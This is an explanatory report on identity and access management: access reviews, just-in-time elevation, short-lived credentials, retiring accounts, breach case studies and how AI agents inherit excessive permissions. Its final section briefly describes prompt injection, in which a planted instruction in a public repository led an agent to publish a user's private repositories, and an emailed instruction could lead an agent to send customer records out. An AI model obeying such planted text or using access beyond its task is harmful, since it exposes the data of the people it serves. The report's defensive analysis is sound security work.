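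If the test cases are much more obvious than real surplus access, the firm will overestimate how well its reviewers perform. The firm should also tell managers in advance that some items are tests, or they may reasonably feel that the security team is trying to trick them.

Groll and his co-authors also adapted an idea from crowd labelling that does not require known answers. Their software uses each reviewer's past decisions to build a model of how that reviewer would judge other permissions. For each permission a reviewer kept, the models of all the other reviewers then vote on whether to keep or remove it.

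Their first version approved almost everything. Most of the decisions it learned from were approvals, and many models were voting on departments and systems that their reviewers had never dealt with. The researchers therefore gave each model an experience score, based on how closely its reviewer's past decisions matched the one in question. The quality score for a decision to keep a permission is

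quality = total experience of models voting to keep ÷ total experience of all models voting

The software flags a decision if the share of votes for it, weighted by experience, falls below a chosen threshold. For example, suppose eight models with an experience score of 0.1 each vote to keep a permission, and two with a score of 0.9 each vote to remove it. By a simple count, 80 per cent of the votes are for keeping it. Weighted by experience, the share is 0.8 ÷ 2.6, or 31 per cent. The researchers set the threshold at 60 per cent in their test, so the software would flag this decision.

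They tried this on the company's largest set of decisions for one application, where reviewers had kept 34,744 permissions. The software flagged 33 of these, and experts from the partner companies agreed that 30 had been wrongly kept. Four of the errors concerned two employees who had recently left. Their manager knew this and had marked the rest of their access for removal, but a system administrator who didn't know approved these four permissions. Correcting the four errors was less useful to the company than learning that it was sending reviews to people who lacked the information to do them properly.

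The success rate of 30 out of 33 does not show how many errors the software missed. If only 1 per cent of the kept permissions were wrong, there were about 347 errors, and the software found fewer than one in ten. The researchers chose a strict threshold to give the experts a short list. The method also depends on disagreement among managers. If all the managers in a firm approve everything, their models will do the same and the software will find nothing suspicious, though test cases would still expose those managers.

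### Why service accounts are harder to review

All the field results and experiments above concern employees' access, so there is little direct evidence of how well people review service accounts. There is reason to expect worse results, because the clerk can give up applications she doesn't use, as the bank's employees did, but the nightly program's owner has to work out what access it needs from the code, the logs and whatever documentation exists, which takes far longer than 8 seconds.

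The owner also has a stronger reason to approve everything, because a mistaken revocation may not show up until year end and the owner is often on the team that would have to fix the program. No one else is likely to challenge an approval, since the account has no manager and few people outside the team understand it.

The checks on reviewers also work less well for non-human accounts. Crowd labelling relies on similarities between employees, such as job title and department, but a payment program may have no close equivalent. Test cases are harder to invent because an engineer can look up the account and see that it lacks the permission, though that would at least show that the engineer had looked.

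A review of a service account should start with the program instead of its permissions. The owner should confirm that the program still runs, the firm still needs it and its purpose has not changed. She can then compare the account's permissions with the program's code and a full year of logs, and explain any permission that appears in neither. It makes sense to review the account whenever a new version of the program goes live, as well as on the scheduled date, because the program's needs are most likely to change then and the developers still remember why.

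Before the engineer removes a permission, she should test the program as she would when right-sizing it. A second engineer from outside the team should review the accounts that can move money or change other accounts' permissions. This will take longer than an ordinary review, so the invented firm may have to start with the 935 or so accounts that have administrator privileges and review the rest in later rounds.

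## Granting access that expires

An access review removes a permission only if someone decides against it, so permissions stay in place when the reviewer is unsure or absent. Access granted with an end date instead expires unless someone renews it, and the person who wants it has a reason to do so.

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, set expiry dates on all of its staff's AWS entitlements. Engineers let the ones they didn't need expire, and access fell by half. An engineer who helped run the project said that people had been approving this unneeded access every quarter. The account comes from ConductorOne, which sold Instacart the software, and doesn't specify whether the number of permissions or the number of people with access halved. Some staff may also have skipped renewal because it was a nuisance and planned to ask again later, but the quarterly reviews had still left in place a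 lot of access that nobody thought worth renewing.

### End dates on ordinary access

End dates work best when someone can predict how long access will be needed. If a clerk covers for a colleague in payroll for three weeks, the administrator can set her payroll permission to expire on the day the colleague returns, so nobody has to remember to remove it.

Li's *Access Service* describes a tool built by Segment, a customer-data software company, that lets engineers request a role for one day, one week, two weeks or four weeks. For roles they need in their daily work, the tool can instead extend the end date each time they use the role. This saves them several requests a month, but it has the same weakness as right-sizing from logs, because someone who misuses a role every week never loses it. Segment does not offer these extensions for its more sensitive roles.

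Putting end dates on everything would recreate the workload of access reviews. If all 100,000 grants at the invented firm expired every 90 days, staff would face up to 400,000 renewals a year, four times as many decisions as in an annual review. End dates make more sense for temporary cover, project work and powerful permissions, while ordinary access can end when the employee leaves the role.

### Elevation for administrators

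Administrators often need their most powerful permissions for only a few hours at a time. Just-in-time access grants these permissions on request and automatically withdraws them after a limited period. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* calls an assignment "active" if administrators can use it immediately and "eligible" if they must activate it first. Activation can require an extra sign-in check, a written reason or a colleague's approval.

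Razavi's *Just-in-Time Access for AWS at Rippling* describes how a company that sells personnel software grants and removes temporary access. Engineers request access in Slack, a workplace chat program, and see only the access their group may request. A rule written in code sets the maximum duration and lists who can approve the request. Once a request is approved, the tool assigns the permissions and schedules their removal. A log records requests, active sessions and expiries.

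Afterwards, a language model uses AWS's activity records to summarise what the engineer did and compares the summary with the reason he gave. Someone can then follow up on any mismatch. Rippling's tool handles more than 500 requests a month across 80 teams.

Approvers have to understand the system they grant access to. At Segment, one engineering manager used to approve every request for cloud access. The company couldn't just pass the job to its IT team, whose members often couldn't tell whether a task required an administrator role or only read access. Segment instead gave each system a list of approvers who work closely with it. They can refuse a request for too long a period or suggest a weaker role, and nobody can approve their own request. Segment's access tool checks for expired access only once a day, so a one-day grant could last almost two days.

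Google has a similar arrangement for the systems that run its services. As of June 2024, staff eligible for a role could request membership, typically for less than a day, but had to give a reason and get another person's approval. Google also gives them tools that run only a fixed set of commands, which removes most of the need for elevated access. Requests for the most sensitive roles are rare enough that someone checks each one afterwards.

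Privilege creep can continue when people remain eligible to request access they no longer need. An administrator who leaves the database team, for example, may stay eligible for its role. A reviewer who looks only at active permissions sees no excess, yet the administrator can request the role again, and a former colleague may well approve it. Microsoft lets a firm put an end date on eligibility too. The mover process should remove eligibility along with permissions.

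### Counting account-hours

Suppose the invented firm has 50 administrators with standing access, meaning their permissions stay in force whether or not they are using them. In a year, they hold

50 × 24 × 365 = 438,000 account-hours

of privilege. If each administrator instead elevates twice a week for four hours, the total is

50 × 2 × 4 × 52 = 20,800 account-hours

or about 5 per cent of the original.

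Temporal, a software company with more than 150 AWS accounts, made an estimate for its own engineers. It assumed that half of them needed half of the accounts for four hours a day, and its result was also less than 5 per cent. Both estimates use assumed working patterns, not measured ones. If people request elevation every workday morning and keep it for eight hours, they hold it for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, or 23.8 per cent.

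The 5 per cent figure does not mean that risk falls by 95 per cent, because the remaining hours are mostly in the working day, when each administrator has elevated access for 8 hours out of 40. An intruder who gets into the firm's systems on a Tuesday afternoon would therefore find about 10 of the 50 administrators with elevated access, while one who gets in on a Saturday night would probably find none. An intruder who can wait inside one administrator's account will see two elevations a week, each lasting four hours, which is long enough to delete a ledger.

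An intruder in an administrator's session may not have to wait, because he can request elevation himself. He gets it at once if the system approves requests automatically. If a colleague has to approve, he needs a believable reason, but the request appears under the name of an administrator the colleague trusts. An extra sign-in check helps only if he cannot pass it. Temporal acknowledges that just-in-time access alone will not stop a persistent attacker, but expects him to be easier to notice because security staff have far less routine privileged activity to search through.

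### Short-lived credentials for programs

The nightly payment program cannot complete the steps to activate a role, so Microsoft does not let firms make applications eligible for roles. A program can instead use credentials that expire after minutes or hours. It gets them through a version of the sign-in that cloud platforms offer to people.

At Segment, an engineer signs in to Okta, a service that manages the company's sign-ins, and selects an entry such as read access to the AWS test account. AWS accepts Okta's confirmation of her identity and lets her take on the matching role. This is called federated sign-in, so she doesn't need a separate AWS password.

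For a program, the platform that runs it does the vouching. Suppose the nightly program runs on one cloud platform and collects invoices from a file store on another. It gets access in four steps:

1. The platform where it runs gives it a signed statement identifying it.
2. The program sends this statement to the other platform's token service.
3. The token service checks the signature and looks up which role the program may take on.
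4. It issues a token for that role, valid for an hour, for example.

The program repeats the process when it needs another token. The developer never has to put a password for the file store in a configuration file. Temporal recommends AWS roles over permanent user keys because developers then have no fixed credential to rotate or accidentally paste into a code repository.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving programs identities of this kind. Kurtz and Krawiecka list SPIRE as its reference implementation. SPIRE checks properties of a running process, such as which machine it is on, and then issues it a certificate or signed token as an identity document. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that this method can tell apart the thousands of copies of the same software that may run at once, without anyone enrolling each copy.

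SPIFFE identifies the program, but another system has to decide what the program may do. Otsuka and colleagues also warn that the identity document proves only that a trusted process is running, not what it will do next. If a malicious invoice exploits a fault in the payment program, the program still has a valid identity document when it sends money to the wrong account.

A short-lived token limits how long a stolen credential works, but it does not reduce the program's permissions. If the program can always obtain another token, it still has standing access. If a token lasts an hour, an attacker who copies it can use it for at most that long, unless they also control the program's server and can keep requesting new ones.

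| What the attacker has | Fixed password | One-hour tokens, issued at any time | One-hour tokens, issued only from 1 to 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the credential | Access until someone changes it | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour |
| Control of the server | Access until someone changes the password, even if the firm has recovered the server | Access until the firm recovers the server, plus up to 1 hour | At most 2 hours a night until the firm recovers the server |

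The restriction in the last column reduces the program's access from 8,760 hours a year to at most 730, but a payment run that starts late may fail. In all three cases, the program can do the same things while it has access, so the firm still has to limit the program's role to the permissions it needs.

### Results from companies that tried it

ramimac.me's *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023) lists more than 20 companies that have described their own systems for temporary cloud access, the earliest in 2015. The list probably overstates how well the approach works, because a company that tried it and gave up has little reason to write about it.

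Segment's 2021 account is among the more informative because it gives figures from before and after the change to access that expires. Before the change, employees had not used 60 per cent of their privileged access in the previous 30 days. Afterwards, the number of people with privileged access fell by 90 per cent, and no one had long-lived access to the company's privileged cloud roles.

The 90 per cent figure is based on who held access at a given moment. More people had used the administrator roles in the last 30 days than still held them, because some grants had already expired. Expiry therefore removed access that people needed occasionally and could presumably get back by asking. A one-off clean-up based on 30 days of logs would have left those people with standing access.

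Segment measured its own tool, and Instacart's figure comes from a vendor's blog. Neither company reports whether attackers did less damage after the change, and Rippling doesn't either. Their experience is evidence that engineers can work with much less standing access, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm this prevents.

### Slow approvals, routine approvals and emergencies

Staff may be unable to get expiring access when a system fails at night. Tenable, a security vendor, warns that the request tool can fail and approvers may be unavailable outside business hours. A firm can avoid some of these problems by giving on-call staff access for the length of their shift. Segment also has an emergency route with different approval requirements.

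Standing access can also cause outages, because an administrator who can change anything can break it by mistake. Google's Zero Touch Prod project requires every change to a running service to go through automation, a software check or an audited emergency route. Google's engineers classified a sample of outage reports, extrapolated to the rest, and estimated that the project could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages evaluated (USENIX conference slides, 2019). That estimate includes the benefits of automation, so a firm that only adds end dates to access should expect a smaller reduction in outages. It also does not show how often waiting for approval would prolong a repair.

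Approval takes time even on ordinary days. The invented firm's 50 administrators would between them make 5,200 requests a year, or about 20 each working day. If each request took 15 minutes to approve, they would wait a total of 1,300 hours a year. A colleague who receives the same request every week may also stop reading it. Tenable considers just-in-time access a poor fit for daily duties because the extra steps get in people's way.

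Instacart lets software approve requests for low-risk roles, scoring each request on information such as the person's past access and what access similar colleagues have. Staff check the record of approvals once a year. One of Instacart's engineers said the tool had never made a decision they disagreed with, but with a yearly check, a mistake could go unnoticed for months. Automatic approval keeps the end date and the log but removes the second person, who is the main obstacle to an intruder requesting elevated access. Automatic approval is reasonable for permission to read harmless data, but a person should approve access that can move money or change other people's permissions.

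Emergency accounts are a larger exception. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes "breakglass" access, which bypasses the authorisation system completely. It warns that people can start using this access every day and that audits of it can become a formality. Google usually asks the team to review its own emergency use, because colleagues can recognise an action that doesn't fit the work. A team that keeps needing emergency access for the same task probably needs a safer tool for it.

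Two emergency accounts that are always enabled would add 17,520 account-hours a year at the invented firm, nearly as many as all 50 administrators' elevations combined. The firm can make the accounts' credentials harder to steal by keeping them offline. Google does this with the keys it uses if it gets locked out of its own systems, storing them on tamper-resistant hardware.

Access that expires is harder to set up on old systems that accept only a fixed password. The firm can keep the password in a secret store, release it only when someone needs it and change it after each use. Programs can sign in to some stores with a short-lived identity, and Otsuka and colleagues report that HashiCorp's Vault, one such store, added support for SPIFFE in version 1.21. But if the firm cannot change the password automatically, anyone who has copied it can keep using it after their approved time ends.

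### Why standing access remains common for software

For Delinea's 2026 survey, the polling company Censuswide questioned 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries about standing access for non-human identities and AI agents. All of them were using or piloting AI. Delinea dates the data to January 2026. Of those surveyed, 74 per cent said standing access was necessary to meet expectations for uptime, and 73 per cent agreed that it increased risk. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 per cent held both views.

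Delinea also found that 59 per cent of organisations said they lacked a viable alternative to standing access. Delinea sells just-in-time access, so it benefits if firms conclude that they need a new product. Its results suggest that a lack of products is only part of the problem. Asked for the single biggest barrier to reducing standing access, 25 per cent of respondents chose concerns about performance or reliability, while 15 per cent chose the lack of alternatives. Long-lived credentials were the most common way of giving software access, at 35 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for just-in-time authorisation.

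The 74 per cent figure records what decision-makers believe about uptime, and the survey did not test what happens when a firm removes standing access. Segment and Instacart removed it from their staff, who can request access again when it expires. A program has to obtain its next token without help, and its owner will probably want to let it do so at any hour. That lets the nightly payment run continue, but the program then still has standing access, even though each token expires.

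## Retiring accounts and replacing old credentials

A one-hour token expires on its own, but someone still has to close the service account behind it, revoke old OAuth grants and change fixed passwords. Firms often leave this work half done. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes accounts outside central sign-in that attackers entered with stolen passwords. It reports that these accounts very often belonged to people the firm had only partly offboarded, or were old service accounts, many without a clear owner. Okta gives no counts and sells software that closes accounts automatically.

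### When a person leaves

Closing the clerk's directory account stops her signing in to everything that relies on the directory, which may be most of her access but is rarely all of it. A fuller procedure looks like this:

1. Before her last day, her manager and the IT staff list her directory account, any accounts that applications keep for themselves, the shared passwords she knows, the keys she created and the non-human identities that need a new owner.
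2. If a program runs on one of her personal keys, its developers give it an account of its own.
3. When she leaves, IT staff disable the directory account, end her open sessions and revoke her tokens, since a token issued that morning may otherwise work until it expires.
4. On the same day they close the local accounts and change the shared passwords.
5. They delete the accounts once the firm no longer needs them for audits or investigations.

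The firm has to move programs off a departing employee's personal keys early, because a program that signs in as that employee will stop working when the account is disabled. If the firm dismisses someone without notice, it should disable the accounts first and accept that something may break. Local accounts are the easiest to miss. Okta requires the applications it buys to let a central system close accounts automatically, so nobody has to remember each one.

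### When a program is no longer needed

The firm has to choose which events will trigger a service account's retirement and make sure someone is notified when they occur, because there is no resignation to signal that the account is no longer needed.

The clearest occasion for retiring accounts is the shutdown of an application. If the firm replaces the nightly payment program, the project should not count as complete until someone has closed every identity the inventory lists under the program's label. Developers tend to stop the old program and move on. It looks harmless once stopped, but its password still works.

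An owner's departure is a good time to check whether the firm still needs the account, because the new owner has no attachment to it and must learn what it does anyway. If the new owner can't find out, the firm should start the staged removal it uses for orphaned accounts.

The purchasing department is usually the first to learn that a supplier's contract has ended, but it may not know that the supplier holds a token. SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen identities, gives an example in *Salesloft Drift Incident*. It describes itself as "previously a customer" of Drift, a chat tool for websites, yet in 2025 it had to cut off a Drift token that connected to its customer records. The wording suggests that the token stayed active after the contract ended, though SpyCloud does not say when that was. Purchasing staff could prevent this by holding the final payment until the application's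 owner confirms that she has withdrawn the supplier's access.

A long period without a sign-in can identify accounts that the other events miss. A 90-day limit would wrongly flag most accounts used for annual jobs, so at 90 days the software should only check with the owner. Removal can begin after thirteen months.

### Removing an account in stages

A firm can remove an account faster when it knows the account's purpose than when no one has claimed the account. Once the payment program has stopped, its owner cuts the service account's permissions, starting with the right to mark invoices for payment. She then disables the account and deletes it after the next year-end close.

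During the wait after disabling an account, staff should set an alarm on failed sign-ins to it. An attempt to use it means either that a forgotten program depends on the account or that someone has stolen the password.

The owner also has to revoke access at each connected service. Deleting the configuration file removes the firm's copy of the API key, but until the firm revokes the key, the payment provider will accept it from anyone else who has a copy. The same applies to the OAuth grant at the mail service.

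### Replacing a key without an outage

If the firm still needs the account, it can replace the key instead. The safe method is to let the old and new keys work side by side for a while, which many services allow:

1. Create a second key with the same permissions as the first.
2. Put it in the secret store and everywhere else that a program reads the old key, and restart any program that reads its key only at startup.
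3. Watch the old key's last-used date until it stops changing, for long enough to cover the least frequent job.
4. Disable the old key, but keep it for a few weeks so that staff can switch it back on within minutes.
5. Delete it.

Some systems allow an account only one password at a time. On these systems, the firm can create two accounts with identical permissions and move the program from one to the other each time it replaces a password.

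Most failures come from a copy of the old key that nobody knew about, such as one a developer pasted into a quarterly script. Staff can detect that copy by checking the old key's last-used date after the quarter ends.

After a theft, a firm should revoke the old key at once and accept the outage rather than let the old and new keys overlap, because the thief can use the old key for as long as the firm's programs can. Salesloft, which owns Drift, and Salesforce, which hosts customer records for many firms, did this for every Drift customer on 20 August 2025. Clari/Salesloft told administrators on its public security page, the *Trust Center*, that they would have to reconnect Drift themselves.

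### Cloudflare's four leftover credentials

Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, used Okta for staff sign-ins in 2023. On 18 October that year, an intruder who had broken into Okta's systems obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. According to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*, Cloudflare says it noticed the attack more than 24 hours before Okta told it, and Okta says it advised customers on 19 October to replace their credentials. So Cloudflare knew it had to replace its credentials.

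In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare's own account, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report that staff failed to replace one token and three service accounts because they wrongly believed nothing used them. The token gave remote access to the system that held Cloudflare's wiki and bug reports. One service account had administrative rights over the bug database, another could reach the source code, and the third belonged to a separate AWS environment with no customer data.

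The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the theft, and got into the wiki and bug database a day later. He read 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, including some on Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. He also viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to another Cloudflare server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies left its systems but treated them as stolen.

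On 23 November, staff received an automated alert that someone had added the bug-database service account to an administrators' group. They disabled the account 35 minutes later, 36 days after the theft. After another 48 minutes, they found an ordinary-looking user account that the intruder had created with it and could have used to get back in. A firm that disables a stolen account therefore also has to look for anything the thief created with it.

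Prince and colleagues credit firewall rules, access controls and physical security keys with keeping the intruder out of other systems. CrowdStrike, a security company that Cloudflare hired, found nothing that Cloudflare's own investigation had missed.

Staff would have caught the error by going through the list of leaked credentials and marking each one as replaced or disabled, with no third option. If they believe nothing uses a credential, they have good reason to disable it, because either nothing will break or they will soon find out what depends on it.

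Cloudflare assigned a large part of its technical staff to the clean-up from 27 November to 5 January. They replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, but they also examined 4,893 systems and rebuilt every machine in the global network, so the effort spent on replacing credentials alone can't be separated out.

### Microsoft's old test application

Microsoft (2024) announced in January that a Russian state group had been reading some of its staff's email. The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it six or seven weeks later, on 12 January. The group read a very small percentage of corporate mailboxes, but these mailboxes included those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal employees.

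The attackers got in through a test account without multifactor authentication. In guidance for other firms' security teams, Microsoft (2024) explains that the group guessed the password by trying a few likely ones against a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid notice. The group then took over an old OAuth test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It created more applications and used the old one to grant them a role that gives access to mailboxes.

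Microsoft does not say how old the application was or whether anyone still used it. It does say that current policy would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the test system today. The rules for new systems had improved, but someone still needed to apply them to the old ones or shut those down.

Retiring the application when its tests ended would have removed this route to the mailboxes. Cutting its access to the corporate environment, an earlier and smaller step, would have done the same. A regular search for applications with unusually powerful permissions might also have found it. Microsoft now advises customers to look closely at the privileges of identities no longer in use and to remove mailbox access that applications no longer need.

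Replacing the application's secret on a schedule is less likely to have worked. Microsoft does not explain how the group took over the application. If the group added its own secret, as an application's administrator usually can, changing the old one would have made no difference.

The January account was also written before the attack ended. According to Shefferman (2024), Microsoft reported on 8 March that some parts of the attack, such as password guessing, had grown as much as tenfold in February.

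### Salesloft Drift

Companies that put Drift's chat tool on their websites often connected it to Salesforce through OAuth. Salesloft kept the resulting tokens in its own AWS environment. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (SpecterOps, 2025) points out that anyone who broke into that environment could also enter the customers' Salesforce systems, and that most customers probably saw Drift only as an approved application.

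Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the first intrusion to 22 March 2025. The intruder used personal access tokens, long-lived keys that developers create for themselves, to explore Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, search for more secrets and copy repositories. The intruder later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder first got into the GitHub account.

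Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the intruder stole data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. The intruder searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, and also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts through a separate Drift connection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

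One of them was Cloudflare, which traced the intruder's first login to 12 August (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder explored for several days, then on 17 August exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there. It replaced all the tokens and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

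On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention the token theft. Cloudflare did not learn until 23 August that the breach affected it. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, so customers who reconnected promptly may have put new tokens into a system that was not yet safe.

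Different procedures would have helped Salesloft and its customers. Salesloft's long-lived developer keys gave the intruder months of access. During the clean-up, Salesloft and Mandiant stopped allowing access through personal access tokens. Former customers could have withdrawn the OAuth grant when they left. Current customers needed the grant, so no retirement procedure would have removed it, but they could have limited the network addresses it worked from. The intruder tried a stolen Drift token against Okta's Salesforce system and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes the failure to a rule that accepted connections only from approved addresses.

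### How often firms say they replace credentials

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 security professionals for a report it published in March 2026. According to the institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), 8 per cent of organisations replace more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days. The press widely repeated the finding that 92 per cent fail to replace these credentials on a 90-day cycle, but that figure covers all the other organisations, including any that replace a smaller share.

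Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that 59 per cent of organisations replace fewer than half of their machine credentials quarterly and 15 per cent do not know their rate. If these are separate answers to one question, that leaves 18 per cent of organisations, out of the 92 per cent, that replace between half and three-quarters. SANS describes all 92 per cent as failing to replace "the majority", which seems wrong for those 18 per cent.

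According to SANS, people avoid replacing service account credentials because they worry that a new credential will break the account and whatever depends on it, causing downtime. A similar fear keeps administrators from cutting service accounts' permissions.

The answers are self-reported, and 85 per cent of respondents were in the United States. A respondent whose firm has no full inventory cannot know what share of its credentials it replaces, so the true share who don't know is probably higher than the 15 per cent who said so. Greene (2026) says in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* that the sponsors who paid for the research had no part in its design or analysis. Neither SANS summary reports whether fewer breaches occurred at the firms that replaced credentials most often, which a firm would need to know before copying them.

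### Whether fixed intervals are worth the cost

If a firm replaces a key every T days and a thief copies it unnoticed at a random moment, the thief can use it for T/2 days on average. The table compares several replacement intervals for the invented firm, assuming that each of its 17,000 non-human identities has one credential and that replacing one by hand takes 15 minutes. It also gives the chance that a scheduled replacement would have fallen in the 27 days between the Okta theft and the intruder's first attempt at Cloudflare.

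| Interval | Thief's average time | Chance of a replacement within 27 days | Replacements a year | Hours a year by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 100% | 886,000 | 222,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 90% | 207,000 | 52,000 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 30% | 69,000 | 17,000 |
| 365 days | 183 days | 7% | 17,000 | 4,250 |

The usual 90-day replacement cycle would take about ten full-time staff and would most likely not have stopped the Cloudflare intruder. If one replacement in 1,000 broke something, the cycle would cause 69 outages a year, so the fear SANS describes is reasonable. Replacing credentials often enough to stop a thief is practical only if software does it. After the Drift breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of services connected to its Salesforce system every week.

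Even weekly replacement can leave an intruder enough time to act. At Cloudflare, four and a half days passed between the intruder's first login and the export, so a weekly schedule would have had about a 65 per cent chance of interrupting him. That assumes he could not steal the new token, but he probably could have if the supplier had stored it in the same compromised AWS environment.

Replacing credentials only on suspicion takes far less work, but it depends on someone noticing the theft. Drift customers learned of the theft after the intruder had finished taking data from Salesforce. Prompt replacement could still protect the systems whose keys he had found in the stolen text, as it may have done for the 104 tokens at Cloudflare. Replacement also has to be complete, which is hard in a hurry, and Cloudflare missed four credentials in 2023. Perhaps the best argument for a schedule is that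 it gives staff practice, because a firm that has never replaced a key won't know where the copies are in an emergency.

Removing long-lived keys avoids most of this work, so the firm should use short-lived tokens rather than scheduled key replacement wherever it can. Old systems and outside suppliers often don't support them. For those connections, accepting keys only from approved network addresses makes a stolen key much less useful. So does DPoP, a newer OAuth extension that ties a token to the program that requested it. Okta, which sells support for DPoP, acknowledges that many software providers do not offer even address restrictions.

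The invented firm could use software to replace the remaining keys where possible and reserve manual work for the most powerful accounts. Replacing the credentials of its 935 or so administrator-level identities every 90 days would take about 950 hours a year, roughly half of one person's time. The firm could replace the rest only when there is a reason, such as a supplier's breach, the departure of someone who knew the password or an unexplained sign-in, provided that it can then find and disable every copy the same day.

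## How AI agents come to hold too much access

An AI agent signs in with the same kinds of accounts, tokens and keys as any other program. The developer of a nightly payment program can read its code and list the requests it will make. But a language model chooses an agent's requests while the agent is working, so whoever sets up the agent has to guess what it will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this uncertainty tempts developers to give agents a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

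### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose the invented firm wants an agent to answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. The agent has to read the suppliers' emails, look up their invoices and send replies. The firm can let the agent act with the clerk's permissions, create an account for it, or give it the password of an existing service account.

| | Acting for the clerk | An account of its own | An existing service account |
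|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the access | The clerk, on a consent screen | An administrator or developer | Whoever passes on the password |
| Name in the log | The clerk's, sometimes with the agent's | The agent's | The service account's |
| Who can revoke it | The clerk or an administrator, at each connected service | The account's owner or an administrator | The account's owner, by changing a password that another program also uses |

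Letting the agent act for the clerk is usually the quickest option to set up. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a token can carry a field naming the program that acts for the user. If a service doesn't record that field, an invoice the agent changed looks the same in the log as one the clerk changed. Some agents don't need a consent screen. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop can often use the files and sign-ins open to the engineer, and no register lists that access. One advantage of delegated access is that the agent loses it when the clerk leaves, provided that IT staff close her account and revoke the agent's tokens.

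Giving the agent its own account produces a clear log of its actions and lets its owner disable the account without interrupting anyone else's work. But one agent may work for several employees with different permissions, as Michael Scott, the security chief at the data security company Immuta, points out in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026). Suppose an agent serves one clerk in accounts payable and another in payroll, each with 100 permissions, 60 of which they share. The agent needs 140 permissions to do everything either clerk can do. Unless it checks who is asking, each clerk can use 40 permissions through the agent that her own account lacks. The log names only the agent, so an investigator also needs the agent's own records to find out which clerk made a request.

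Letting an AI agent share an existing program's service account takes the least effort, but it is the hardest arrangement to govern. For example, an agent that only needs to look up invoices might be given the password of a nightly payment program, which also lets it mark invoices for payment. Nobody approved that access for the agent, because the original approval was for the program. If an invoice changes overnight, nobody can tell from the log which of the two changed it. Cutting off the agent requires changing the password, which also stops the payment run until someone updates the program.

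One agent can combine these arrangements, for instance by reading mail for the clerk and using a service account for the ledger. It may also pass work to a second agent. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth works well when authority is handed over once, but it has no standard way to track authority through several handovers. The log after the last handover may not identify the person who started the work.

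### Inheriting an employee's excess

If the clerk has 100 permissions and the agent's task needs three, an agent acting with all of hers holds 97 it doesn't need. Let H be the number of permissions she holds, N the number her job requires and T the number the task requires. If the task is part of her job and she has everything the job requires, the agent's excess is

H − T = (H − N) + (N − T)

The first bracket is the clerk's own excess access, which the firm should have removed. The second is access that she needs for other work but the agent doesn't. If 22.8 per cent of permissions are surplus, as the specialists estimated on average, she should have lost about 23 of the 97 and should keep the other 74.

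A perfect access review would therefore leave the agent with 74 surplus permissions. Cleaning up employees' access helps, but about three-quarters of what the agent inherits is excessive only because its job is narrower than the employee's. If each of the invented firm's 300 agents acts for one such employee, together they hold 29,100 permissions they don't need. About 6,840 of those come from employees' privilege creep. The firm's list of 100,000 grants would not change, because it records what employees may do, not which programs can act for them.

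Delegated access doesn't have to include everything the user can do, but the narrower options may still be broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. If the user can access 50 repositories, and each tool in each repository counts as one permission, the assistant has about 2,000 permissions but needs only two of them for this task.

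A task can also have more than one set of permissions that is sufficient and cannot be cut further. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for programs that use their services. It found multiple such sets for 3.2 per cent of the Google tasks and around 30 per cent of those on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office software. These sets always allowed different operations, so someone still has to choose between them.

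Excess access is more dangerous when an agent inherits it from an employee. A clerk may never use her old payroll access, but an agent may try whatever its tools allow. An agent also reads text written by strangers, and its language model may follow instructions hidden there, an attack called prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this.

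### How an agent's access grows

Agents often gain abilities one connector at a time. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools offered by programs called MCP servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, warns that an attacker who manipulates an agent can use the combined abilities of all its connectors. One connector might read customer records, another might read incoming mail and a third might send messages outside the firm. Each could pass a separate review, but together they let a stranger email the agent instructions to send customer records out. *MCP-38* also describes servers that request more permissions as developers add features and keep those permissions after the features are removed.

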